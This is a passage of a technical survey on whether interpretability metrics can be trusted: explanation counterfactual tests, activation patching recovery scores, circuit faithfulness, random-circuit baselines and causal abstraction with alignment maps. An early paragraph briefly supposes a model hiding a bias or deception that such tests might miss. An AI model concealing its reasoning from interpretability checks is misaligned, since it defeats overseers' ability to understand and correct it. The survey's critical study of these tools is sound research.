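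A more serious gap is that the definition of gameability excludes only strategies that use no information about which words matter, and someone who reads the text can often guess which ones do. In one of Siegel and colleagues' examples, inserting "exultantly" before "enjoy" turned the hypothesis that a teacher wants her class to enjoy a field trip into a contradiction, and the model's explanation mentioned the word. In another, the hypothesis was about whether a man was outdoors. Inserting "greyish" before "building" moved the model from 99.8% confidence in "neutral" to 93.8% confidence in "entailment", and the explanation didn't mention the word. A different model with no information about the first one's workings might well have mentioned "exultantly" and left out "greyish" too.

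A good score could therefore mean that the model's answers depend on the words a reader would expect and that it has learned to write plausible explanations. This could also explain some of the improvement with size, if larger models change their answers for more sensible reasons. Siegel and colleagues acknowledge that plausible and faithful explanations probably conflict little on commonsense tasks. The tests would be least reliable where people most want to use them, such as when a model has a reason to hide a bias or a deception. An input-only baseline, in which another model writes the explanations from just the text and the answer, would help.

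Another way to check a metric is to test it on models whose reasons are known. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, gave two copies of a model different false information that leads to the same answer. For example, if one copy is given the information that Rihanna is a researcher and the other that she is a lawyer, both should answer no when asked whether she is a singer. Each copy's explanation is unfaithful to the other copy, so a good metric should score the faithful explanation higher. All seven metrics they tested, including the Counterfactual Test with random words, often failed to beat a random baseline. Yes-or-no metrics are at a disadvantage because ties count as failures, and metrics with continuous scores did better. In the main experiments, the false information came from the prompt and the explanations were synthetic, so the results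 may not apply to explanations that models write themselves.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measures how much an explanation helps another model predict what the first one will do, without searching for particular words. The predictor sees a question, the first model's answer and a related question, and must predict the answer to the related question. The score is the gain from also seeing the explanation:

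$$\text{simulatability gain} = \text{Acc}_{\text{with explanation}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without explanation}}$$

Copying the original question into the explanation should gain nothing, because the predictor has already seen it. The same comparison would be useful for descriptions generated from a model's activations, which can also repeat the input. But an explanation can still raise this score by helping the predictor solve the problem. If the first model is usually right, a predictor that gets more answers right will match it more often, even if the explanation doesn't describe how the first model reached its answer.

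## Circuits: how a recovery score can reach 100 percent

Researchers use patching to find the components that produced a network's answers. An explanation in words may help a reader predict those answers, but it doesn't identify the components. Much patching research uses the indirect-object task, in which a language model reads "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary", the name that has appeared only once.

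*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) traced how GPT-2 small solves this task. The model has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads that copy different information between positions. According to the paper, some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others stop later heads from attending to "John", and a last group copies the remaining name to the output.

The usual score for this task is the logit difference. A logit is the raw score that a model gives a token before it converts all the scores into probabilities. For this prompt,

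$$\Delta = \text{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \text{logit}(\text{John}).$$

GPT-2 small's average logit difference over 100,000 prompts was 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them. A difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. It doesn't measure how probable either name is compared with other words, because lowering both logits by 10 leaves the difference unchanged. The average probability of the right name was only 49%.

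*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) generally recommends continuous scores like this one over accuracy, which counts each prompt only as right or wrong and so misses a component's partial effect. The choice of metric can change the findings. In a test of how GPT-2 XL recalls facts, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that the last token of the subject accounted for more of the effect when measured by probability than by logit difference.

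### Copying the finished answer

Patching takes three runs. The clean run uses the original prompt. The corrupted run uses a prompt with a different answer, such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, Mary gave a drink to". The patched run repeats the corrupted one with a single activation copied in from the clean run. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) gives the standard formula for normalized recovery:

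$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupted}}}{\Delta_{\text{clean}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupted}}} \times 100\%$$

Suppose the logit difference is 3 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run. A patch that raises it to 1.5 recovers (1.5 + 3)/(3 + 3), or 75%. A patch with no effect recovers 0%, and one that restores the clean output recovers 100%.

Patching the last layer's output at the final position always recovers 100%, because the model computes its next-token logits from that activation. If a researcher copies the activation from the clean run, the patched output is the clean output, so $\Delta_{\text{patched}} = \Delta_{\text{clean}}$ and the fraction equals 1. This works for any task and any network, including a randomized one, as long as the two prompts give different outputs. The perfect score doesn't show that the last layer computes who receives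 the drink, since that layer may only pass on an answer from earlier layers.

The same thing happens at the input. The two example prompts differ in one token, so copying that token's vector before the first layer turns the corrupted prompt into the clean one. Copying the activations at every position after any layer also guarantees 100%. A map of recovery scores is informative only between these extremes, where it can show the layer at which the answer moves from one position to another. Patching the output of a single head is more specific, because it copies only what that head adds. Patching a single learned direction, as in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), is narrower still, but it can change the output through a pathway that is normally dormant.

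### Keeping the whole model

A claim about a circuit covers many components at once. To test it, researchers run the model on an ordinary prompt but knock out everything outside the circuit, which means putting replacement values in place of those activations. Wang and colleagues used three criteria:

- **Faithfulness:** the circuit performs the task as well as the whole model.
- **Completeness:** the circuit contains every component that the model uses for the task.
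- **Minimality:** the circuit contains no component that is irrelevant to the task.

They measured faithfulness as the share of the model's logit difference that the circuit retains:

$$\text{circuit faithfulness} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{circuit}}}{\Delta_{\text{model}}} \times 100\%$$

This is the recovery formula with the corrupted value set to zero, roughly the value expected from a model that has lost all information about the names.

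Completeness is a separate requirement because networks contain backup components. Wang and colleagues found backup heads that copy the right name only when the main name-copying heads are missing. A circuit without the backups could match the model on ordinary prompts but would react differently if someone removed one of the main heads. Their circuit of 26 heads retained 87% of the logit difference and improved on a simpler circuit that was also faithful, but it failed their hardest test.

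The whole model, taken as its own circuit, is perfectly faithful because nothing lies outside it to replace, so $\Delta_{\text{circuit}} = \Delta_{\text{model}}$. It is also complete. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that only a preference for small circuits rules it out.

A circuit test can leave much more of the model running than the circuit's description suggests. The 26 heads make up 1.1% of all combinations of head and token position in GPT-2 small. But Wang and colleagues left every MLP in place, and the model can't do the task without the MLPs after the first layer. The 87% therefore measures the 26 heads and all the MLPs together.

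*A Implies B* (2024) does the same with larger models that solve short logic problems. A circuit of 13 heads in Gemma-2-9B retained 94% of the logit difference, and a circuit in Mistral-7B retained 98%, but the experiments replaced only the other attention heads. The paper also tested an empty circuit, in which every head carried activations from a prompt with a different answer. The ratio of the resulting logit difference to the original was −1.0, so each model preferred the other prompt's answer as strongly as it had preferred the right one. The MLPs therefore can't produce the right answer without the circuit's heads. The heads also depend on one another, since removing any one of four groups from the Gemma circuit lowered the ratio to between −1.11 and 0.17.

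A looser test can also keep connections that the circuit leaves out. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studied circuits defined as lists of connections between components. The strict test keeps only the listed connections, while a common looser test keeps every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one on the list. The looser test raised the circuits' accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

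### Averaging over prompts

Suppose the model's logit difference is 3 on each of two prompts, and the circuit's is 6 on one and 0 on the other. Both average 3, so the circuit's faithfulness is 100%, even though its logit difference is twice the model's on the first prompt and it favors neither name on the second. A circuit with logit differences of 8 and −2 would also score 100%, although it would favor the wrong name on the second prompt.

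Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences across prompts, then divided the circuit's average by the model's. Miller and colleagues computed a percentage for each prompt, then averaged the percentages, and got much higher scores for the same circuit. For example, if the model's logit differences on two prompts are 1 and 5 and the circuit's are 2 and 4, the averages are equal and the first method gives 100%. The separate percentages are 200% and 80%, so the second method gives 140%. Prompts on which the model is nearly undecided can dominate the second method because their denominators are close to zero. Both methods give 100% to the circuit that gave 6 and 0, since its separate percentages are 200% and 0%.

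This kind of cancelling affected the published circuit. The middle half of its scores on individual prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues concluded that the circuit performs the task faithfully on average but not on many individual prompts.

Measuring the error on each prompt before averaging solves the problem. The squared error of the 6-and-0 circuit is $((6-3)^2 + (0-3)^2)/2 = 9$, whereas a circuit that matched the model on both prompts would have an error of 0. Another option is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is never negative, so errors on different prompts can't cancel, and it accounts for every word the model might produce.

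### Choosing what to put in place of the rest

As with deleted pixels, the score also depends on the replacement value. The simplest choice is zero, but later components may rely on an activation's usual value. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results, so they used averages over prompts with three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the shop, Naomi gave a drink to". Such an average keeps what these prompts have in common, including that a name should come next, and removes information about which name. A third method, resampling, takes the activations from one other prompt.

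Miller and colleagues listed six such choices researchers must make and found that seven earlier studies had used seven different combinations. They then varied the test on the indirect-object circuit.

| Change to the test | Effect on faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Replacing single connections instead of whole components | Much higher |
| Using activations from another prompt instead of averages | Lower |
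| Replacing activations at every token position instead of specific ones | Lower |
| Averaging over more prompts to get the replacement value | Higher |
| Testing on prompts that mention the repeated name first | Higher |

Some versions of the test gave scores above 100% or below 0%, and Miller and colleagues remark that Wang and colleagues would have been much less confident in their circuit had they seen such results. The version closest to Wang and colleagues' hypothesis replaces single connections at specific positions, and its median score was well over 100%. A score above 100% means the circuit favors the right name more strongly than the full model does, which is a mismatch just as a score below 100% is.

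One reply is that different replacement values test different things. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny transformer compiled from a program, so its true algorithm is known. The program calculates what share of the characters so far are the letter x. One connection carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Replacing its activations with those from another input (resampling) therefore leaves the information intact, and the circuit doesn't need the connection. The circuit does need it when the replacement values are zeros, because they destroy the information. Earlier work had judged three automatic discovery methods against the circuit required when zeros are used, and all three appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues judged them against the circuit required under resampling, all three recovered it perfectly.

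On this view, a researcher who wants the circuit to include the decision to output a name should use zeros, and one who takes that decision for granted should use averages. That is a good defence of the choice, but it doesn't explain why a circuit should become more faithful when the average covers more prompts.

### Six published circuits against random ones

Another way to interpret a faithfulness score is to compare it with the scores of random circuits. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) tested six published circuits, two from compiled transformers and four that researchers had discovered in trained ones. It measured the error on each prompt separately, so errors in opposite directions couldn't cancel.

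The first three tests are strict. The equivalence test checks whether the circuit and the full model outperform each other about equally often. The independence test removes the circuit and checks whether the remaining model's performance is unrelated to the full model's. The minimality test checks whether any connections in the circuit matter no more than randomly added ones. Both compiled circuits passed all three tests. The table shows the results for the other four circuits and the size of the random circuits that each one beat.

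| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality | Beat random circuits with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction (continuing a repeated sequence) | Fail | Pass | Pass | 30% of the model |
| Docstring (naming the next variable in Python documentation) | Fail | Fail | Pass | 30% of the model |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail | 90% of the model |
| Greater-Than (completing a range of years) | Fail | Fail | Fail | 90% of the model |

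Shi and colleagues built each random circuit by adding random paths from the model's input to its output until the circuit reached a given size. They drew 100 circuits of each size and tested whether the published circuit was more faithful than at least 90% of them. The indirect-object and Greater-Than circuits passed this test against random circuits that contained 90% of the model, so their faithfulness is not due to chance.

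The 90% and 30% in the table don't mean that these two circuits are better than the others, because larger circuits have an advantage in this test. A random circuit that contains a published one will usually match it, and a large circuit is less likely to be contained by chance. If a circuit needs 100 connections and each has a 90% chance of being in the random circuit, the random circuit will include all 100 only about 3 times in 100,000. Shi and colleagues estimated how often their random circuits contained the published ones, and the results roughly agreed with the faithfulness comparison. By that standard, the induction circuit came closer to the ideal than the Docstring circuit, although both had beaten random circuits of the same size.

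Testing a circuit on fewer prompts makes it more likely to pass the strict equivalence and independence tests, because these tests pass any circuit for which they find no significant difference or dependence. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often their tests miss a real difference.

The two circuits that failed every strict test also contained unnecessary connections. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the connections in the Greater-Than circuit and about 20% of those in the indirect-object circuit without making either circuit less faithful.

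Measuring the damage from removing a circuit proved less reliable than measuring what the circuit can do alone. For the indirect-object and Greater-Than tasks, knocking out the circuit did more damage than knocking out the entire model when activations were replaced with those from another prompt, but not when they were replaced with zeros. Replacing every activation makes the model behave normally on the other prompt, while replacing only the circuit's activations mixes the two prompts, which may be more disruptive. A large drop in performance is therefore weak evidence that a circuit contains the mechanism.

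### Preferring the worse of two circuits

People also use faithfulness scores to choose between circuits, and discovery algorithms search for circuits that score well. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether the score chooses correctly between two circuits of the same size. Their faithfulness score $F$ is the negative KL divergence between the outputs of the model and the circuit, averaged over 100 prompts. Their yardstick $Q$ is how often the circuit gives the model's answer on 100 other prompts. For Greater-Than, $Q$ is instead how often the circuit completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. The score misranks a pair if

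$$Q(B) > Q(W) \quad\text{but}\quad F(W) > F(B),$$

where $B$ is the better circuit and $W$ the worse one.

They compared two groups of circuits. For the first, they took published circuits and swapped some of their parts for other parts of the model, keeping the size constant. The second group came from four discovery algorithms run on the same tasks. The table gives, for each replacement value, the share of pairs that the score misranked.

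| Circuits compared | Another prompt | Average | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited: indirect object | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Edited: Greater-Than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Edited: Docstring | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Edited: Acronym (predicting the letters of an acronym) | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |
| Discovered by EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| Discovered by EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| Discovered by ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
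| Discovered by Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

When the replacement activations came from another prompt, the score ranked the worse of two discovered circuits higher in 13.2–24.4% of pairs. Choosing at random would misrank about half of the pairs that aren't tied, so the score is informative. Its mistakes were also small, with an average loss of only 0.9–2.0 percentage points of agreement. Geng and colleagues tested each of the 100 prompts with three sets of replacement activations, so when each prompt has a single answer, one percentage point is 3 answers out of 300. Some of the misrankings may therefore be sampling noise.

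With zeros, the misranking rate among edited circuits on Greater-Than rose from 4.4% to 53.4%, and the circuit wrongly ranked higher was on average 25.5 points less accurate. Changing the formula didn't solve the problem. Geng and colleagues also scored the discovered circuits for the four tasks by logit difference and probability difference. In 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons, all three scores ranked the worse circuit higher.

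They attribute the errors to what they call context distortion. The components in a circuit take inputs from components outside it, so replacing the outside activations changes the circuit's inputs. A circuit may score well because it performs well on these changed inputs, not because it resembles what the model normally does. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs with a gap of at least half a percentage point. In both circuits of each pair, they restored the same subset of outside activations to their values in the intact model. In 96 cases, they found a restoration that reversed the ranking, both on the prompts used for the search and on new ones. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of outside connections was enough.

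The reversals held on new prompts, so they are unlikely to be accidents of the search. But the search could try up to 50 restorations per pair. If it could reverse correct rankings just as easily, the result would show only that the rankings are fragile. Restored activations may also supply information that the circuit couldn't have computed itself, as Geng and colleagues acknowledge.

$Q$ may suffer from context distortion too, because they measure it by running the circuit with everything outside it replaced by activations from other prompts. The 53.4% for zeros is therefore partly a disagreement between two replacement values. Miller and colleagues would expect this disagreement, because a circuit tested with zeros has to do more of the computation itself. When both $F$ and $Q$ use other prompts, the remaining disagreement may come from one comparing whole probability distributions and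 the other comparing only the chosen answers. A "worse" circuit here is one that reproduces fewer of the model's answers under resampling, but it could still describe the mechanism more accurately.

Even published circuits can do badly on this measure. The indirect-object circuit gave the model's answer 99% of the time, but the Docstring circuit, which had passed Shi and colleagues' minimality test, did so only 34% of the time. Circuits from three of the four discovery algorithms did slightly better on average.

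### How hard is it to beat a random circuit?

Bayat Makou and colleagues reached a more favourable result in June 2026. They tested five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on sequences of words in which the opening words recur. The models had to copy the word that followed those opening words the first time. Some datasets used only rare words, and others only common ones. The researchers used the ACDC algorithm, which removes connections that barely affect the output, to find 75 circuits. They then compared each circuit with 100 random sets of the same number of connections, and every circuit outperformed all 100.

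This baseline is easy to beat, because they drew the connections uniformly from the whole model without requiring them to join up. Copying a word relies on a chain of connections from the input to one head, then to a second head, and then to the output. The circuits in the largest model kept 2.8% of its connections on average. A random set of that size has a probability of $0.028^3$, or about 1 in 46,000, of containing all three links of a given chain. Other chains in the model could also copy the word, but a random set will probably contain few complete ones.

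Bayat Makou and colleagues preferred ACDC to EAP and EAP-IG because EAP and EAP-IG rank each connection separately and may select broken chains that don't form a working circuit. In the models with more than 160 million parameters, EAP-IG circuits recovered only 2–15% of the model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79–99%. Even connections selected for their importance can do badly, so beating connections drawn at random proves little.

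Shi and colleagues' random circuits are harder to beat because they consist of complete paths and can be much larger than the circuit under test. Geng and colleagues' edited circuits are harder still because they share most of their parts with the original. Exchanging 5% of the indirect-object circuit's connections lowered its agreement with the model from 99.0% to 94.7%, and exchanging 20% lowered it to 66.2%. A researcher who claims that a circuit's particular connections carry out the task should show that it beats versions with a few of them exchanged.

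The most demanding baseline may be a circuit that the same algorithm found on different data, because both circuits come from the same kind of search. Bayat Makou and colleagues made this comparison too. Their circuits for rare and common words contained different connections, but this may not mean that the models handle the two kinds of word differently. When they added the connections found for only one frequency range to a core shared by all, accuracy on the other ranges rose 81–97% as much as on the range itself. Repeated searches on the same frequency range also returned different circuits. In the largest model, two such circuits shared on average only 38% of their combined connections.

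The comparison can detect a real difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. They confirmed by direct intervention that six of the models used different components for the two rules. In those six, the circuits for the two rules differed in function as well as in structure.

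## Matching a network to an algorithm: fitting a random model

A circuit lists the components that carry out a task, but not what they compute. To show that a network follows a particular algorithm, researchers often use causal abstraction. They change one step of the algorithm, change the matching part of the network, and compare the effects. If the effects always agree, they conclude that the network implements the algorithm. But if the method for matching steps to parts of the network is flexible enough, even a randomized network can pass this test.

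### One intervention, step by step

A common test task presents four objects and asks whether (a = b) = (c = d). The answer is true if both pairs match or if neither does. One algorithm computes a = b, computes c = d and then compares the results. Another computes a = b, then does the rest in one step. Both always give the right answer, so you can't tell from a network's ordinary answers which one it uses.

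An interchange intervention can do this. It is a form of patching that makes the same swap in the algorithm and in the network. For example, the base input might be (A, A, B, C), for which the answer is false, and the source input might be (D, E, F, F).

1. In the algorithm, replace the base's value for a = b (true) with the source's (false). Now neither pair counts as matching, so the algorithm outputs true.
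2. Run the network on the source and save the part of the activation that supposedly holds a = b.
3. Run the network on the base, overwrite that part with the saved values and let the later layers finish.
4. Check whether the network also outputs true.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps after which the network and the algorithm agree:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{\text{swaps after which both give the same output}}{\text{all swaps}}$$

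With two equally common answers, guessing scores about 50%.

The second step requires deciding which part of the activation holds the variable. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions alone does not show where the network represents each variable. An alignment map $\phi$ specifies these locations. It is an invertible function that rewrites an activation $h$ as an equally long list of numbers and assigns some of them to each variable. The swap takes the numbers assigned to the variable from $\phi(h_{\text{source}})$ and the rest from $\phi(h_{\text{base}})$, then applies $\phi^{-1}$ to turn the mixed list back into an activation.

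### Learning a rotation

The simplest map leaves the activation alone and assigns whole neurons to variables. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, use a tiny network to show how this can fail. The network decides whether two inputs are both 1. It computes

$$h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2$$

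and outputs true if $h_1 + h_2 > 1.8$. Take the base (0, 1) and the source (1, 1). Giving the base the source's first input should change the answer to true. If one treats $h_1$ as the first input and swaps it, the sum is only 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network still outputs false. But the activation is just the input rotated by 20 degrees. If one rotates it back, swaps the first number and rotates again, the sum is 1.88 and the network outputs true.

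Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to look for such a rotation. The researcher chooses a layer and how many numbers to assign to each variable. DAS then adjusts the rotation so that the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's as often as possible, while keeping the network's weights fixed.

Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to a three-layer network with 16 neurons per layer that had learned the equality task. The table shows the IIA for three algorithms, with eight numbers assigned to each variable.

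| Variables in the algorithm | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both a = b and c = d | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Only a = b | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Only the identity of a | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

These scores are the best of three runs, measured on the same data used to train the rotation. A search over groups of neurons, without rotation, reached only 0.60 for both equalities in the first layer.

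Even a perfect IIA can mislead us about what the network has computed so far. In a second experiment, a BERT model classified pairs of sentences that differed in one word, and DAS found a perfect match for the variable "the first word entails the second". But Geiger and colleagues could split the matching part of the activation into two pieces that stored the two words, with an IIA of up to 0.98. At that layer, the model had apparently stored the words but not yet computed the relation between them. The same check on the equality network scored only 0.51, so the relation seems to have been present there.

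### A map for every algorithm

Causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if any invertible map is allowed, one with perfect IIA exists for every network and every algorithm that meet five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
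- From every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to give each of the algorithm's variables a place in the right order, with at least one neuron per layer to spare.
- The network solves the task.

Most of these conditions are mild. Sutter and colleagues proved that the second holds with probability 1 for transformers with random weights, if we ignore rounding.

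The proof constructs a map that works like a lookup table. Because every input has its own activation, $\phi$ can produce lists in which each number identifies the input. After a swap, the numbers from the source still identify the source, and the rest identify the base. In the example above, the mixed list amounts to "base AABC, with a = b taken from DEFF", which is enough to work out that the algorithm would output true. No ordinary input produces this list, so $\phi^{-1}$ can send it to any unused activation, and the proof chooses one that makes the later layers output true. Such an activation is always available, because there are only countably many mixed lists but uncountably many activations that lead to each output. The map has already done the comparison, so the later layers don't have to.

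The fifth assumption covers runs without a swap. In those runs, $\phi$ and $\phi^{-1}$ cancel out, so the network's output is unchanged. But IIA counts only runs with a swap, so a map can score perfectly on a network that can't do the task.

### Perfect scores from random weights

The theorem doesn't guarantee that training can find such a map, or that the map will work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained three kinds of map: the identity, which uses neurons as they are; linear maps, equivalent to the rotations in DAS; and non-linear maps, which are small neural networks with exactly invertible layers.

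On the equality task, the linear maps gave the same pattern as in the table above, with much lower scores in the last layer. The non-linear maps were nearly perfect in all three layers, so the scores no longer indicated where the network keeps the two comparisons. On networks with random weights, the most complex maps still scored over 80%.

The non-linear maps could not fit every algorithm. They scored near 50% on the one that stores only the identity of a, although the theorem suggests that a perfect map exists. When trained on 1.28 million swaps, the map scored no more than 55% even on those swaps. When trained on 1,000, it scored over 99% on them, which suggests that it could memorize a small set but lacked the capacity for a large one.

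Sutter and colleagues also tested networks trained to use a known algorithm. The task was to evaluate (a = b and c = d) or (c = d and e = f). One algorithm computes the two bracketed parts. The other computes c = d once and combines it with (a = b or e = f). In a network trained to use the first algorithm, linear maps in the second layer scored perfectly for that algorithm and about 75% for the other. With non-linear maps, the difference almost disappeared. A network trained to use the second algorithm gave a similar result, with non-linear maps scoring perfectly for both.

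They then tested four Pythia language models, with 31 million to 410 million parameters, on the indirect-object task. Their algorithm has one variable, whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA, and uses it to choose between the two names. The non-linear map scored 100% on randomized networks of every size. The two smallest models never learned the task, even with full training. The map could still align them with the algorithm, though less accurately after training than before. The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map was nearly perfect from the start. The scores of linear maps, by contrast, rose roughly in step with the model's own accuracy and came close to perfect only at the end of training.

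The perfect scores came from sentences that the map had not seen in training, so it hadn't just memorized them, but it had seen the names they contained. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, they could no longer find a working map for the randomized 410-million-parameter model. For the trained model, the non-linear map still scored perfectly and the linear map scored reasonably well. The map for the random network had therefore probably learned how particular names appear in its activations, while the trained network's activations contained something that carried over to new names. This comparison covers one model and one layer, and the search for a map can fail even when a model has learned the task, as happened with one of five other training runs of the same model.

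### Why intervening doesn't solve the problem

A flexible alignment map can do all the computing except the final step from activation to output, even though interventions were meant to avoid the problem of over-powerful probes by making the network itself produce the answer. Before the swap, $\phi$ extracts information about the inputs, as a probe does. After it, $\phi^{-1}$ writes an activation that leads to the required output. The map is trained with the algorithm's answers as labels, and random weights are good enough for the one step left to the network.

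Sutter and colleagues draw this parallel, and note that researchers never settled how complex a probe should be. Alignment maps have the same problem, which is the dilemma in the paper's title. Linear maps may miss variables that the network encodes non-linearly, but unrestricted maps can match a network to almost any algorithm, and no principle determines how complex a map to allow. Sutter and colleagues found the linear maps' scores more believable because those scores tracked the model's accuracy, but admit that they can't justify this intuition formally. The linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may have learned part of the task.

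### Waking a dormant pathway

An earlier dispute is about patching along a single direction, where the map is linear. Let $v$ be a direction of length 1, and let $h_A$ and $h_B$ be the activations on two prompts. Patching from A into B gives

$$h' = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\,v.$$

The patch can change the output only if the prompts differ along $v$ and the later layers respond to $v$. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed that $v$ can get these two properties from two unrelated directions at right angles to each other:

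$$v = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,(v_{\text{disconnected}} + v_{\text{dormant}}).$$

The prompts differ along the disconnected direction, but that direction doesn't affect the later layers. The dormant direction would affect them, but it has the same value on both prompts.

Suppose an activation has only these two numbers, with $h_A = (2, 0)$ and $h_B = (-2, 0)$. Patching the first number has no effect because the later layers ignore it, and patching the second replaces 0 with 0. Patching along the diagonal gives $(0, 2)$. The dormant second number is now 2, a value it takes on neither prompt, and the output changes. An analyst might conclude that $v$ carries the variable that distinguishes the prompts, although the network did not use this pathway on either one.

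MLP layers are especially prone to this because their hidden activations have more dimensions than their outputs, so their output weights must ignore many directions. Makelov and colleagues expect a misleading direction in every MLP layer that lies between two components communicating a variable. In GPT-2, DAS found a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to encode the positions of the names in the indirect-object task, although Wang and colleagues had found that this layer contributes almost nothing. The same mechanism may explain why researchers can edit a fact in a layer that doesn't appear to store it. Makelov and colleagues don't reject DAS. They also used it to find a direction for name position in the running sum that passes between layers, and confirmed that direction's role with other experiments.

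*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) objects to the word "illusion". The test for an illusion removes the part of $v$ that the later weights ignore and checks whether the patch still works. The paper applies this test to a network that copies a number $x$. The network's hidden activation is $(x, 0, x)$ and its output weights are $(0, 2, 1)$, so the third neuron carries the signal. Patching that neuron from a run with $x = 5$ into one with $x = 1$ changes the output from 1 to 5. But the neuron's direction, $(0, 0, 1)$, is partly in the ignored space. Removing that part leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and a patch along this vector raises the output only to 1.8, so the test would reject the third neuron even though it is the correct answer.

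This counterexample depends on the length of the remaining vector. Wu and colleagues report that the original code rescales the vector to length 1. They expected this to widen the gap, but the rescaled patch gives an output of exactly 5. This doesn't show that the test works, because this network's output depends on only one direction, so the rescaled test would accept any direction that affects the output.

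Their broader argument, which doesn't depend on the example, is that inputs naturally cause variation in directions that later layers ignore, so a faithful direction may well be partly in the ignored space. Wu and colleagues also question the experiments. In the MLP layers, the directions had an IIA of only 0.0–4.2%, on a task that GPT-2 gets right 91.6% of the time. Makelov and colleagues had relied on the average change in logit difference, which can be substantial even if the top answer rarely changes. The low IIA is a good reason to doubt that the experiments found a convincing false variable, but it doesn't affect the two-direction construction.

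Both sides agree that such patches can change the output but disagree about what this reveals. Makelov and colleagues consider whether the network carries the variable in two places whose effects normally cancel, but find it implausible that almost every intervening MLP layer would do so. Wu and colleagues would regard a well-supported case as a discovery about the network's hidden causal structure.

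### Linking unrelated directions

Sutter, Yao and colleagues continued the dispute in November 2026 with *Parasite Features*. They argued that the real issue is whether the network normally connects the direction that distinguishes the inputs with the direction that changes the output, rather than the ignored space. They call the result a parasite feature if a map links two causally unrelated directions, even if the network uses each direction for something else. The pairs that Makelov and colleagues described are a special case.

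They proved that an invertible linear map can create such a link with perfect IIA if one direction separates the inputs into two tight groups and another reliably controls the output. The map turns the difference between the groups towards the second direction and stretches it enough to change the output. A similar theorem holds for rotations under stricter conditions.

To test this, they tried to make the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb is singular or plural, so that "The woman next to the counter" would continue with "are". No competent model of English follows this rule. They applied a rotation, then a free linear map on just two of the resulting numbers. In Pythia 1B, swapping gender this way strongly shifted the verb, while rotations alone had a weaker, less consistent effect.

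A researcher might believe their second case. When Llama 3.1 8B adds 27 and 64, it may store whether to carry a one. If so, replacing that variable with its value from 18 + 11, where there is nothing to carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations alone had failed to find such a variable, but the slightly more flexible map succeeded. However, deleting the two directions it used lowered the model's accuracy on additions only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after deleting random pairs. The map had apparently joined a direction that registers whether a carry is needed to one that shifts the answer by ten. The same carry signal could also be made to shift answers by other amounts.

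The deletion result is inconclusive because other components may compensate and, as Jiang found with probes, a property can survive the deletion of a few directions. For further evidence, Sutter and colleagues moved activations to many points in the two-dimensional space and recorded the outputs. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. In the parasitic cases, both groups of inputs lay where the output didn't change, and the direction separating the groups was perpendicular to the direction that changed the output.

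### What each safeguard assumes

Restricting the search to linear maps blocks the lookup-table proof, but it assumes that networks encode variables linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) wrote in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that they knew of no variable that a pretrained large language model encodes non-linearly, although there are examples in small recurrent networks. Both papers by Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence of non-linear encoding, including work that found numbers arranged on a helix. A linear search may miss a non-linear variable, so a low score doesn't show that the variable is absent, and parasite features show that a high score doesn't prove it is present.

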